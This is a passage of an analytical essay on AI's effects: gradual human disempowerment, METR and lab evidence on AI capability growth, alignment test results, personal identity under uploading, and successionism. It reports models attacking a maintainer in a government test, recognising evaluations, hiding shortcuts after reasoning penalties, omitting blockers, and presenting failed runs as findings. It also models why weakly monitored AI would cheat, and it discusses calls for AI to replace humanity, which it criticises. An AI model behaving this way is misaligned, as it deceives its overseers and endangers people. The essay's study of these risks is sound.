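Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the parliament building. Machines that followed orders might have stormed it. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some governments that rely on oil revenue neglect theirs.

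Losses in one area can make losses in the others worse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and AI-written media can persuade voters that the laws are sensible. This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, so aligning each system with its owner wouldn't solve the problem.

This is a serious problem for Suleyman's plan, because people could keep the formal right to control AI after losing the ability to exercise that right. British monarchs still have to approve every law, but none has refused since 1708. Microsoft's rule that a model must accept being shut down would do little to help a country that couldn't feed itself without its models.

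The argument is a weaker objection to guardianship, whose supporters already accept that people would lose power. But control could pass gradually to thousands of competing AI systems that nobody had chosen as guardians or tested for benevolence. People who hoped to bargain with AI would also lose their bargaining power over time.

One reply is that people could live on what they own instead of wages, as pensioners and shareholders do. If they owned the AI companies, growth would make them richer, and firms would still have to please them. But ownership is very unequal, and it lasts only as long as governments protect it. Pensioners are protected because they have votes and their countries depend on their children's work, but owners in a fully automated economy might have neither protection.

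Another reply is that everyone could have a loyal AI adviser that would notice the danger and help people organise against it. This is probably the best reason for hope, since today's voters have nothing like it. Yet people often understand a problem and still can't solve it together. A company that heeded its adviser's warning against automating would lose business to competitors that went ahead.

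Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly also supports this case, because a slow spread would give societies decades to adapt. It wouldn't remove the pressure to replace people, though, and societies can easily put off dealing with slow changes.

Governments could also reserve some jobs for humans by law, such as those of judges, senior officials and soldiers, and tax AI to pay everyone an income. This would keep institutions dependent on people even after AI could do the work better. The disadvantage of using humans would grow as AI improved, and it would be hardest to accept in the army, where a country that insisted on human soldiers might have to fight one that used AI.

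## What the evidence shows about AI's pace, effects and reliability

A government deciding which jobs to reserve for people would want to know what AI can do, how quickly that is changing, and whether to trust it with the other jobs. Researchers have much better evidence on these questions than they had a year ago, but AI companies hold some of the most informative data and won't publish it.

### How fast AI is improving at long tasks

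The best-known measure of AI's progress is the "time horizon", which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

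P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which the AI has a 50 percent chance of success, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 80 percent of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. An AI that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

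In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Horizons grow tenfold a year at the new rate, compared with a little more than threefold at the old one. If the new rate continued, they would reach a person's working year (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028, rather than in mid-2030 at the old rate.

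The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. The doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying every task's length by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

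An error that grew with task length would change the line's slope, and METR has the least data on long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a single result. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she called her forecasts much too conservative, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. November's figure is close to her first guess, but METR has changed the tasks since she made the forecast, so nobody can score it exactly.

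Fithian (2026) argues in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked. The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is much steadier above 30 minutes, so this doesn't account for the recent growth.

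### AI research inside the companies

METR's tasks have clear instructions and require no prior knowledge of the project, and a computer can mark most of them. OpenAI's records of its own research cover tasks that are closer to ordinary work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to hand over.

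AI agents' success rates vary widely by task, which averages don't show. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these records contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The estimate extrapolated from benchmark scores is 33 times the length that OpenAI's records support and 41 times the length that Google's support. His figures imply that the real length is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

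One curve fits both the 12-minute figure and the success rate of nearly half on two-to-four-hour tasks, though the two seem incompatible. With a horizon of 2.3 hours and a β of 0.57, the formula above gives a success rate of 80 percent at 12 minutes, 46 percent at three hours and 37 percent at six, close to OpenAI's figure of 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. So success falls very slowly as tasks get longer, and agents fail at a fifth of the tasks that would take a person 12 minutes. Length can't be the main reason for those failures. Missing context is more likely, and some of the tasks may have been impossible for anybody.

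Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do 27 hours of an employee's job, and METR says much the same. His data are weaker evidence against fast progress, since the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examined whether AI is speeding up AI research, using internal benchmark scores, data on computing power and staff interviews provided by Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI's help probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 for the overall conclusion.

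This wasn't a controlled experiment, so other changes at Anthropic could account for part of the increase. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but outsiders can't check that finding because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

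Even a real doubling in research speed isn't an intelligence explosion, because progress might not keep accelerating. If AI's help made research twice as fast and it stayed at that speed, ten years of progress would take five. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had realised. The doubling also rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back from the start, though it could still do so later. He has therefore moved a long way towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards.

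A lot depends on whether people or AI systems have the ideas. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Staff interviewed for the November figures complained about the agents' research judgement. They attributed the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

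If AI agents regularly chose research directions that turned out well, sceptics would lose one of their best reasons for expecting self-improvement to be slow. People who expect an intelligence explosion should become less confident if AI does a growing share of the research for another year or two and the speed-up remains about twofold.

### Mathematics, and work that is harder to check

AI's most impressive results are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

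In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers that much of computing depends on. As Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*, the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n tables takes about n<sup>2.25</sup> steps. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with eight for the schoolbook method. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

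The way developers train AI is one reason to doubt that it will soon be superhuman at everything. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the answers that a checker accepts. This works very well when the checker is fast, inexpensive to run and accurate, as a program that checks formal proofs can be. Nobody has a program that can check whether a foreign policy is wise.

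A checker also helps after training. If a model solves a problem in only 1 percent of its attempts, it has a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, and the checker can pick out the correct answer. Without a checker, a person has to read 300 answers, nearly all of them wrong, and may not recognise the right one. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 percent of its problems. That is a strong result in mathematics, where failed attempts do little harm, but the same success rate would be unacceptable in surgery.

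METR's November tests included some tasks that are harder to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up in other fields. Skill is uneven even between those two fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

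AI's progress in other fields may only lag behind its progress in software. METR found similar exponential growth in several of them, starting from different levels. If AI's time horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that field is two years behind if both horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost four years behind if they double every seven months. It is unclear whether progress can stay that fast in fields where checking results is slow or a matter of opinion.

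Epoch tested AI on its own employees' work, such as planning research and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

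A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Benchmark scores therefore appear to be a poor guide to how useful a model will be in an office.

A model can score 82 percent and still fail most tasks. If a task has ten criteria and the model has an 82 percent chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14 percent of the time (assuming the failures are independent, which they probably aren't). At 98 percent per criterion, it meets all ten 82 percent of the time. Models could therefore go quite suddenly from failing most of these tasks to passing most of them.

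Epoch's results have two limits, which bias them in opposite directions. Epoch is a small organisation made up largely of people who study AI, so its work isn't typical of the economy. It also removed a chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, its results will understate what AI can do.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google, tests AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of them correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions, they averaged 86 percent. Most of the mistakes involved visual perception. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 14 percent failure rate doesn't measure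 how often AI fails in daily use. The results do show that a model can solve a famous problem and still be unreliable on simple visual questions.

### Effects on the economy and in the laboratory

If AI can do so much, its effects should appear in the economic figures. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of annual growth over the past two years. Labour's share of income has changed more. The International Business Times reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half.

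The second figure fits Amodei's fear that machines will replace workers and the machines' owners will keep the money. But labour's share falls whenever profits rise faster than pay, whatever the reason. These are totals for the whole country, and they don't show what would have happened without AI.

Even a large effect could be hard to see in productivity statistics. Suppose AI made a tenth of all work twice as fast. The same output would take 5 percent fewer hours, so output per hour would rise by about 5.3 percent. Spread over five years, that is roughly one percentage point a year, which other influences on productivity could easily obscure.

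Epoch's test suggests why the gains might arrive late. A report might take an employee four hours. If an AI drafts it in minutes but someone needs three hours to find and fix the mistakes, the firm saves about an hour. The next model may be only slightly better, but if its draft needs just a ten-minute check, the firm saves nearly four times as much.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects too, because firms and laws take time to change. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore consistent with almost every theory and give no reason to prefer one of these theories to another. But they are evidence against predictions that the economy would be unrecognisable by now.

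Researchers might do better to look where people use AI most. METR (2026) ran an experiment comparing how fast software developers worked with and without AI, but more and more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helps least, so the results would understate its benefits. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of how much more. The developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but not whether it makes them faster. Asking them doesn't help much either. When METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff, it pointed to earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

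Laboratory results show what might reach the economy later. In November OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a task previously done mostly by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, about 11 percent of the designs bound, and there was evidence of binding for all five targets, according to UA.News. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

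An 11 percent success rate is very useful here because laboratory tests can identify the designs that work. Someone who tests 20 designs has about a 90 percent chance that at least one will bind. But binding is an early step, so while OpenAI's result supports the claim that AI can speed up discovery, it is not evidence about the human trials that Amodei's critics were complaining about.

The two sides' predictions differ more clearly for 2030. If AI meets standards like Epoch's on most office work and firms adopt it widely, but productivity still grows at 2 percent a year, people who expect rapid change will find that hard to explain. Several years of 5 percent productivity growth would be equally hard to explain for people who expect change to take decades.

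### Whether AI behaves as intended

In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took hostile and deceptive action against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access and some safeguards were off, so the test is poor evidence of how often ordinary users would see this behaviour.

The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes a replay of the situation in which telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when the institute asked it separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so the ability to identify an action as harmful evidently isn't enough to stop a model from taking it.

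Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. In a made-up example, an old model attacks in 40 percent of runs and a new one in 20 percent. The new model may be better behaved, or it may recognise the test in half the runs and never attack in those, while still attacking in 40 percent of the rest. In the second case, it would be as dangerous as the old model outside the test.

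OpenAI has the same difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. OpenAI's safety document for the model, which Mowshowitz quotes, also reports more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

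Training can make a model look better than it is to anyone who judges it by its written reasoning. Google reported that during one training run it had mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

These problems also affect the evidence on pace. A model can get a high score without doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious runs before counting them as successes.

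### Why good conduct now says little about stronger systems

A model that never fails in testing could still fail often in use. If it behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 runs of the same kind. A company that ran it a million times a day could still see almost 3,000 failures a day.

That calculation assumes that future runs resemble the tests, which stops being true when a system is stronger than its overseers. Today people can check most of what AI does, so a model that cheats has a good chance of being caught. Suppose that getting away with cheating is worth 1 to a system and getting caught is worth −1. If people catch it nine times out of ten, it loses 0.8 on average by cheating, so it behaves. If a stronger version with the same goals is caught only one time in ten, it gains 0.8 on average,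 so it cheats. The system's earlier good conduct was a result of how well people were watching, and so was very weak evidence of what it wanted.

This simple model assumes that the AI decides whether to be honest by weighing the consequences. A system that valued honesty for its own sake would stay honest however poorly people monitored it. But the two kinds of system look the same while monitoring is good, as in MIRI's comparison with a board game.

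Good behavior in tests is still some evidence that a model is reliable, because it rules out a model that misbehaves even when it will obviously be caught. Some systems in 2026 haven't passed even that test. Good behavior is stronger evidence when the model has a real opportunity to misbehave and sees no sign that anyone is watching, but such situations get harder to stage as models get better at recognizing tests.

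Optimists could make their case much stronger by correctly predicting, for several generations in a row, how a more capable model would act when nothing indicated that it was being observed. If hidden misconduct instead rose with capability, or kept turning up in models that had passed every test, people who trust today's AI would have good reason to stop trusting it.

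## Whether merged humans or AI successors would count as humanity's survival

Even if people could fully trust a superintelligence, they would still have to decide what it should preserve. Someone who merged with machines might eventually have no living brain cells, and some technologists would be content for AI that was never human to take over entirely. Whether humanity would have survived in either case depends on what has to continue, and philosophers have given several answers.

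Whether merged humans or AI successors would count as humanity's survival depends on what has to continue. The strictest answer is that people are living animals. In *The Human Animal* (1997), the philosopher Eric Olson argues that a person lasts as long as their organism does, whatever happens to their memories. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person goes where their consciousness goes, so a prince whose mind moved into a cobbler's body would still be the prince. A more recent view is that a person is a pattern of information, which could run on any suitable machine. The loosest answer leaves persons out and requires only that the things that make life valuable continue.

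| What has to continue | Neurons replaced bit by bit | Brain copied, then destroyed | New AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living body and brain | No | No | No |
| A person's psychology, without a break | Yes | No | No |
| The pattern of a mind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whatever is valuable | If the new minds have it | If the new minds have it | If the new minds have it |

Most people's intuitions move between rows depending on how a case is described, as the philosopher Bernard Williams showed in 1970. If someone tells you that they will torture you tomorrow, but will first replace your memories with somebody else's, you will probably be just as frightened, which suggests you expect to stay with your body. But if they describe the same procedure as two people swapping bodies, you will probably expect to go with your memories.

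### Slow replacement and copying

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a brain being gradually replaced by a computer program. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, measures a thin layer of brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the real layer and the program, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the patient notices no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and starts on the next. In the end the skull is empty, and a patient who never lost consciousness is running on a computer. Moravec thought a person was a pattern and a process, and he called the rest "mere jelly".

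Chalmers turned the idea into an argument about a man called Dave. Engineers replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. After the first month, he is surely still Dave. If no single replacement turns him into somebody else, the fully artificial Dave at the end is the same person as the original.

This reasoning has a well-known weakness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. The replacement is also less gradual than it sounds. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each monthly batch would contain 860 million, or about 330 a second if the replacement were spread evenly over the 100 months.

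The standard thought experiment about copying a person comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth scans a traveller and destroys his body, and another machine builds an exact replica on Mars out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the scanner and thinks the journey worked. On a later trip, a new scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. Few people in his place would take much comfort in knowing that their replica on Mars will live for decades.

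Chalmers applies the same point to uploading. If a scan leaves Dave unharmed, the program made from it isn't Dave, because Dave is still there. Killing him afterwards couldn't turn the program into him, so it is hard to see how killing him during the scan could.

Yet both procedures could produce exactly the same program. They seem different because slow replacement never leaves more than one Dave, he is awake and going about his life throughout, and nobody can point to a moment when he died.

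A puzzle from Thomas Hobbes makes this difference look much less important. He imagined a crew replacing a ship's planks one by one while somebody kept the old planks and rebuilt the ship from them. If Dave's surgeon likewise kept every old neuron alive and reassembled them in another body, there would be two Daves after 100 months, and the one with the original brain would have a very good claim to be the real one. Slow replacement had seemed safe partly because the surgeon discarded the old neurons.

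### Parfit's view that identity may not be what matters

Parfit concluded that people were asking the wrong question. His main argument starts from the fact that some people survive losing most of one half of their brain. Suppose each half of your brain could support your memories and character, and surgeons moved one half into a new body and destroyed the other. You would presumably wake up in the new body.

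Now suppose both halves of your brain survive, each in its own body. The two people who wake up can't both be you, because they are not the same person as each other, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Strictly speaking, you have ceased to exist. But each half's operation went as well as it would have if the other half had been destroyed, and Parfit thought a double success could hardly be as bad as death.

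Parfit thought what matters is that someone in the future has your memories, intentions and character because you had them. Usually there is only one such person, so we call that person you. He thought this relation was worth about as much if it came through a replicator as through an ordinary brain. He also described ordinary survival as about as bad as being destroyed and replaced by a replica.

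Many people find this impossible to believe, and the case of the traveller with the damaged heart shows why. But the objection that copying fails because there might be two copies has an awkward consequence. If an upload is you only when no other copy exists, your survival could depend on whether a technician in another building forgot to delete a backup.

Parfit's relation also comes in degrees, which matters to anyone who expects to keep enhancing their mind for centuries. Suppose the changes replace 1 percent of someone's memories and character each month. About 55 percent of the original would be left after five years, 9 percent after twenty, and a quarter of 1 percent after fifty. No month would feel like dying, but on Parfit's view, the longer the changes continued, the less reason the original person would have to care about the later one as themselves.

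### Schneider's objections

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people who want to merge with AI are far too confident about what would happen to them. In *Artificial You* (2019), she imagines a shop that sells enhancements, such as a "Human Calculator" that gives users extraordinary mathematical ability. A customer who bought enough of them might cease to exist and be replaced by a more intelligent person.

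Her main objection is to the pattern view, which many enthusiasts for merging hold. The view needs an account of how much a pattern can change and still be the same pattern, and nobody has a good one. The account must allow some change, or learning a language would kill you, but if it allows every change, the view no longer rules anything out.

Copying causes a second problem, since two computers could run the same pattern while being two different people. To solve this, Schneider proposes that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. An upload fails this test because uploading sends information about a brain to a machine somewhere else. She also objects to calling the mind a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, and can't be in a room or feel pain as a mind can.

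A more basic worry is that an artificial brain might not be conscious. Chalmers argues against this. If Dave's experience faded as the engineers replaced his neurons, at some stage he would see only a faint pink while sincerely insisting that he saw bright red. He would be rational and attentive but completely wrong about his own mind, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. Some blind patients with brain damage do insist that they can see, but their reasoning, unlike Dave's, is impaired.

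Chalmers assumes that the replacement parts do everything relevant that neurons do. Schneider doubts that real chips would, and proposes replacing a part of the brain that supports consciousness and checking whether the patient loses any experience. This test could reveal a bad chip, but neither it nor Moravec's button could prove that a chip worked, because a chip that perfectly imitated the neurons would make the patient report that everything was fine, whether or not it was.

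### Someone deciding whether to merge

Using an AI assistant raises none of these problems, and an implant that reads signals from the motor cortex hardly raises them. They become serious when a device replaces the parts of the brain used for thinking and memory.

A rough calculation shows that whether someone should agree to be uploaded can depend on how long they would otherwise live. Suppose a healthy person has 40 years left, and a company offers to destroy their brain and run an upload for 200 years. The person thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the upload would be conscious and, if so, a 20 percent chance that it would be them. They can then expect 0.6 × 0.2 × 200 = 24 years as an upload, so they should refuse, but they should accept if they had only one year left.

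Someone who agrees with Olson would put the second chance at zero and refuse even on their deathbed, unless they were glad to leave something like a child behind. A follower of Parfit would leave the second chance out, because once they know what the upload would be like, there is no further fact to be uncertain about. They could then count the expected gain as 120 years and accept while still healthy. People who care about an unbroken psychology could ask for slow replacement, which might raise the second chance to 90 percent and the expected gain to 108 years.

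Asking earlier customers wouldn't show whether they had survived uploading, because a replica would remember walking into the clinic and report that it had survived even if the customer had died. Schneider recommends humility about the metaphysics, and for a healthy person that means waiting, because a destroyed brain can't be restored. Parfit's arguments could make the loss seem smaller, but you would have to be very sure of them to risk your life on them.

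### The successionists' case

Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Its supporters think the successor's merits are what count, so their view doesn't depend on whether uploading preserves anyone.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor" to humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes a symposium Faggella held on the subject in New York in September 2025, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences and moral values that people can't imagine, he saw no reason to insist that humans keep carrying it. A researcher at a large AI company told Samuel that he wouldn't mind if nobody survived, because AI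 had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

That last argument is weak even on the pattern view. A language model trained on your letters contains a few traces of your mind, but a library also contains traces of its authors' minds, and nobody thinks that keeps them alive.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, reasons differently. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think succession inevitable:

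1. No government or other organisation controls what humanity as a whole does.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

He concluded that power would pass to AI or to people augmented with AI. His four reasons support a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about whether intelligence brings power apply to the fourth reason. Even if all four were true, they wouldn't make the outcome good. Death is inevitable too, but people still have reason to regret it and put it off.

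Sutton also gives a reason to welcome succession. From what he calls the point of view of the universe, stars came first, then planets, then life, and now life is producing designed beings. He thinks people should be proud of this. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he also recommended meeting succession with courage and a sense of adventure. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

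Patel replied that kinship matters little, since nobody would happily hand the future to the Nazis just because they were human. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said parents can still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton then suggested that any change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to reconcile with Sutton's other statements. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as accepting that AIs might "displace us from existence" and telling people not to resist.

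### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that Elon Musk hoped in 2014 that people weren't "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and that he wrote in April 2025 that they increasingly seemed to be. On 5 October 2026, however, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions to the post, including that of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines.

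The post doesn't quite say that, because Musk didn't say what should happen to people, and a bootloader usually stays on the computer after it has finished. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he still had concerns about AI safety.

He gave more detail in an interview broadcast two weeks later. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) reports that he expects superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, mostly watching them from a distance. He wants developers to give AI a deep curiosity about the universe, so that it finds human civilisation too interesting to destroy. People would survive in that future but have little say in it. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because chimpanzees are endangered.

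Musk's standard of success had changed, and he could now describe it without mentioning how people fared. He had once taken the opposite position in a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* recounts that Page predicted many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers their own species.

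### Worth, consciousness and scale

The successionists' moral argument has roughly these premises:

1. What matters is something like conscious wellbeing, and it matters equally whoever has it.
2. AI could have more of it than people can, in far greater numbers.
3. The best future is the one that contains the most of it.

Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. If humanity stood in the way of a future in which conscious AIs had far more wellbeing, the theory implies that humans should give way. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accepts that this conclusion follows and takes it as a reason to reject the theory. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar objection in 1974 with his "utility monster", a being that gets so much more pleasure out of any resource than everyone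 else that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Hendrycks thinks conscious AI could become such a being.

Not every successionist shares the first premise. "Effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, value intelligence, complexity and the use of energy. That standard is stranger than wellbeing, because machines that felt nothing could meet it perfectly by using up whole galaxies, even if nobody was there to enjoy the result.

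For successionists who care about wellbeing, a great deal depends on whether AI is conscious. Faggella interviews the British astronomer about this condition in *Martin Rees*, an episode titled with the claim that if they're conscious, we should step aside. But nobody has a test for whether an AI is conscious. Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model's description of its own feelings is very weak evidence that it has any. Chalmers's argument about Dave doesn't help much either, because it covers machines that copy a human brain part by part, which today's AI doesn't do.

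Consciousness wouldn't be enough, since a conscious successor could be miserable or cruel. A mistake would also be hard to correct once nobody was left to notice it. Successionists and utilitarians who take these doubts seriously have a good reason to keep people around for a very long time.

The premise about scale makes caution harder to defend, because it can outweigh almost any doubt. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives. Even a one in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of bringing that about would mean an average gain of 10<sup>18</sup> lives, more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. Someone who reasoned this way would sacrifice everyone on Earth for a tiny improvement in those odds. That seems to me more like a sign that the method fails with very large numbers and very small chances than a discovery about ethics.

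The argument also assumes a conflict that may not exist. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that discusses giving super-efficient digital minds 99.99 percent of resources and people the remaining 0.01 percent. He says this would leave people living in a terrarium. Whether it would depends on which resources are divided. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so people would get at least 10 million. If only the Earth's land were divided, they would get about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly half the area of Belgium. In both cases the AIs would give up only 0.01 percent of the total, so even a strict utilitarian would gain very little from getting rid of people.

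Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose would pick the AIs. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimates that about 10 percent of people working in AI would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5 percent because it would be fitter to survive. These are one person's guesses, so they show little about how common the views are. Utilitarianism is also compatible with being wary of extinction, and many utilitarians have spent their careers trying to prevent it.

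### The people who already exist

Hendrycks instead proposes Eigenism, a theory under which you care about others in proportion to how closely you are connected to them. Parents may put their own child before a stranger, and people may put humanity before AI, without treating strangers or AIs as worthless.

This matches how most people live, but it doesn't by itself stop huge numbers of AIs from outweighing people. If each AI counts for only a trillionth as much as a neighbour, 10<sup>58</sup> of them still count for as much as 10<sup>46</sup> neighbours. To protect people, the weights have to fall to zero or the total weight given to strangers has to be capped. Connection could also favour some AIs over people, since someone who talks to an AI companion every day might feel much closer to it than to a person on another continent.

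Samuel objects to Sutton's starting point, the universe's point of view, because she thinks the universe doesn't have one. Things have value to somebody, and, as she writes in Vox, "we're valuable to us". A parent who loves a child doesn't need to prove that the child is the best one available, and wouldn't swap it for a cleverer one.

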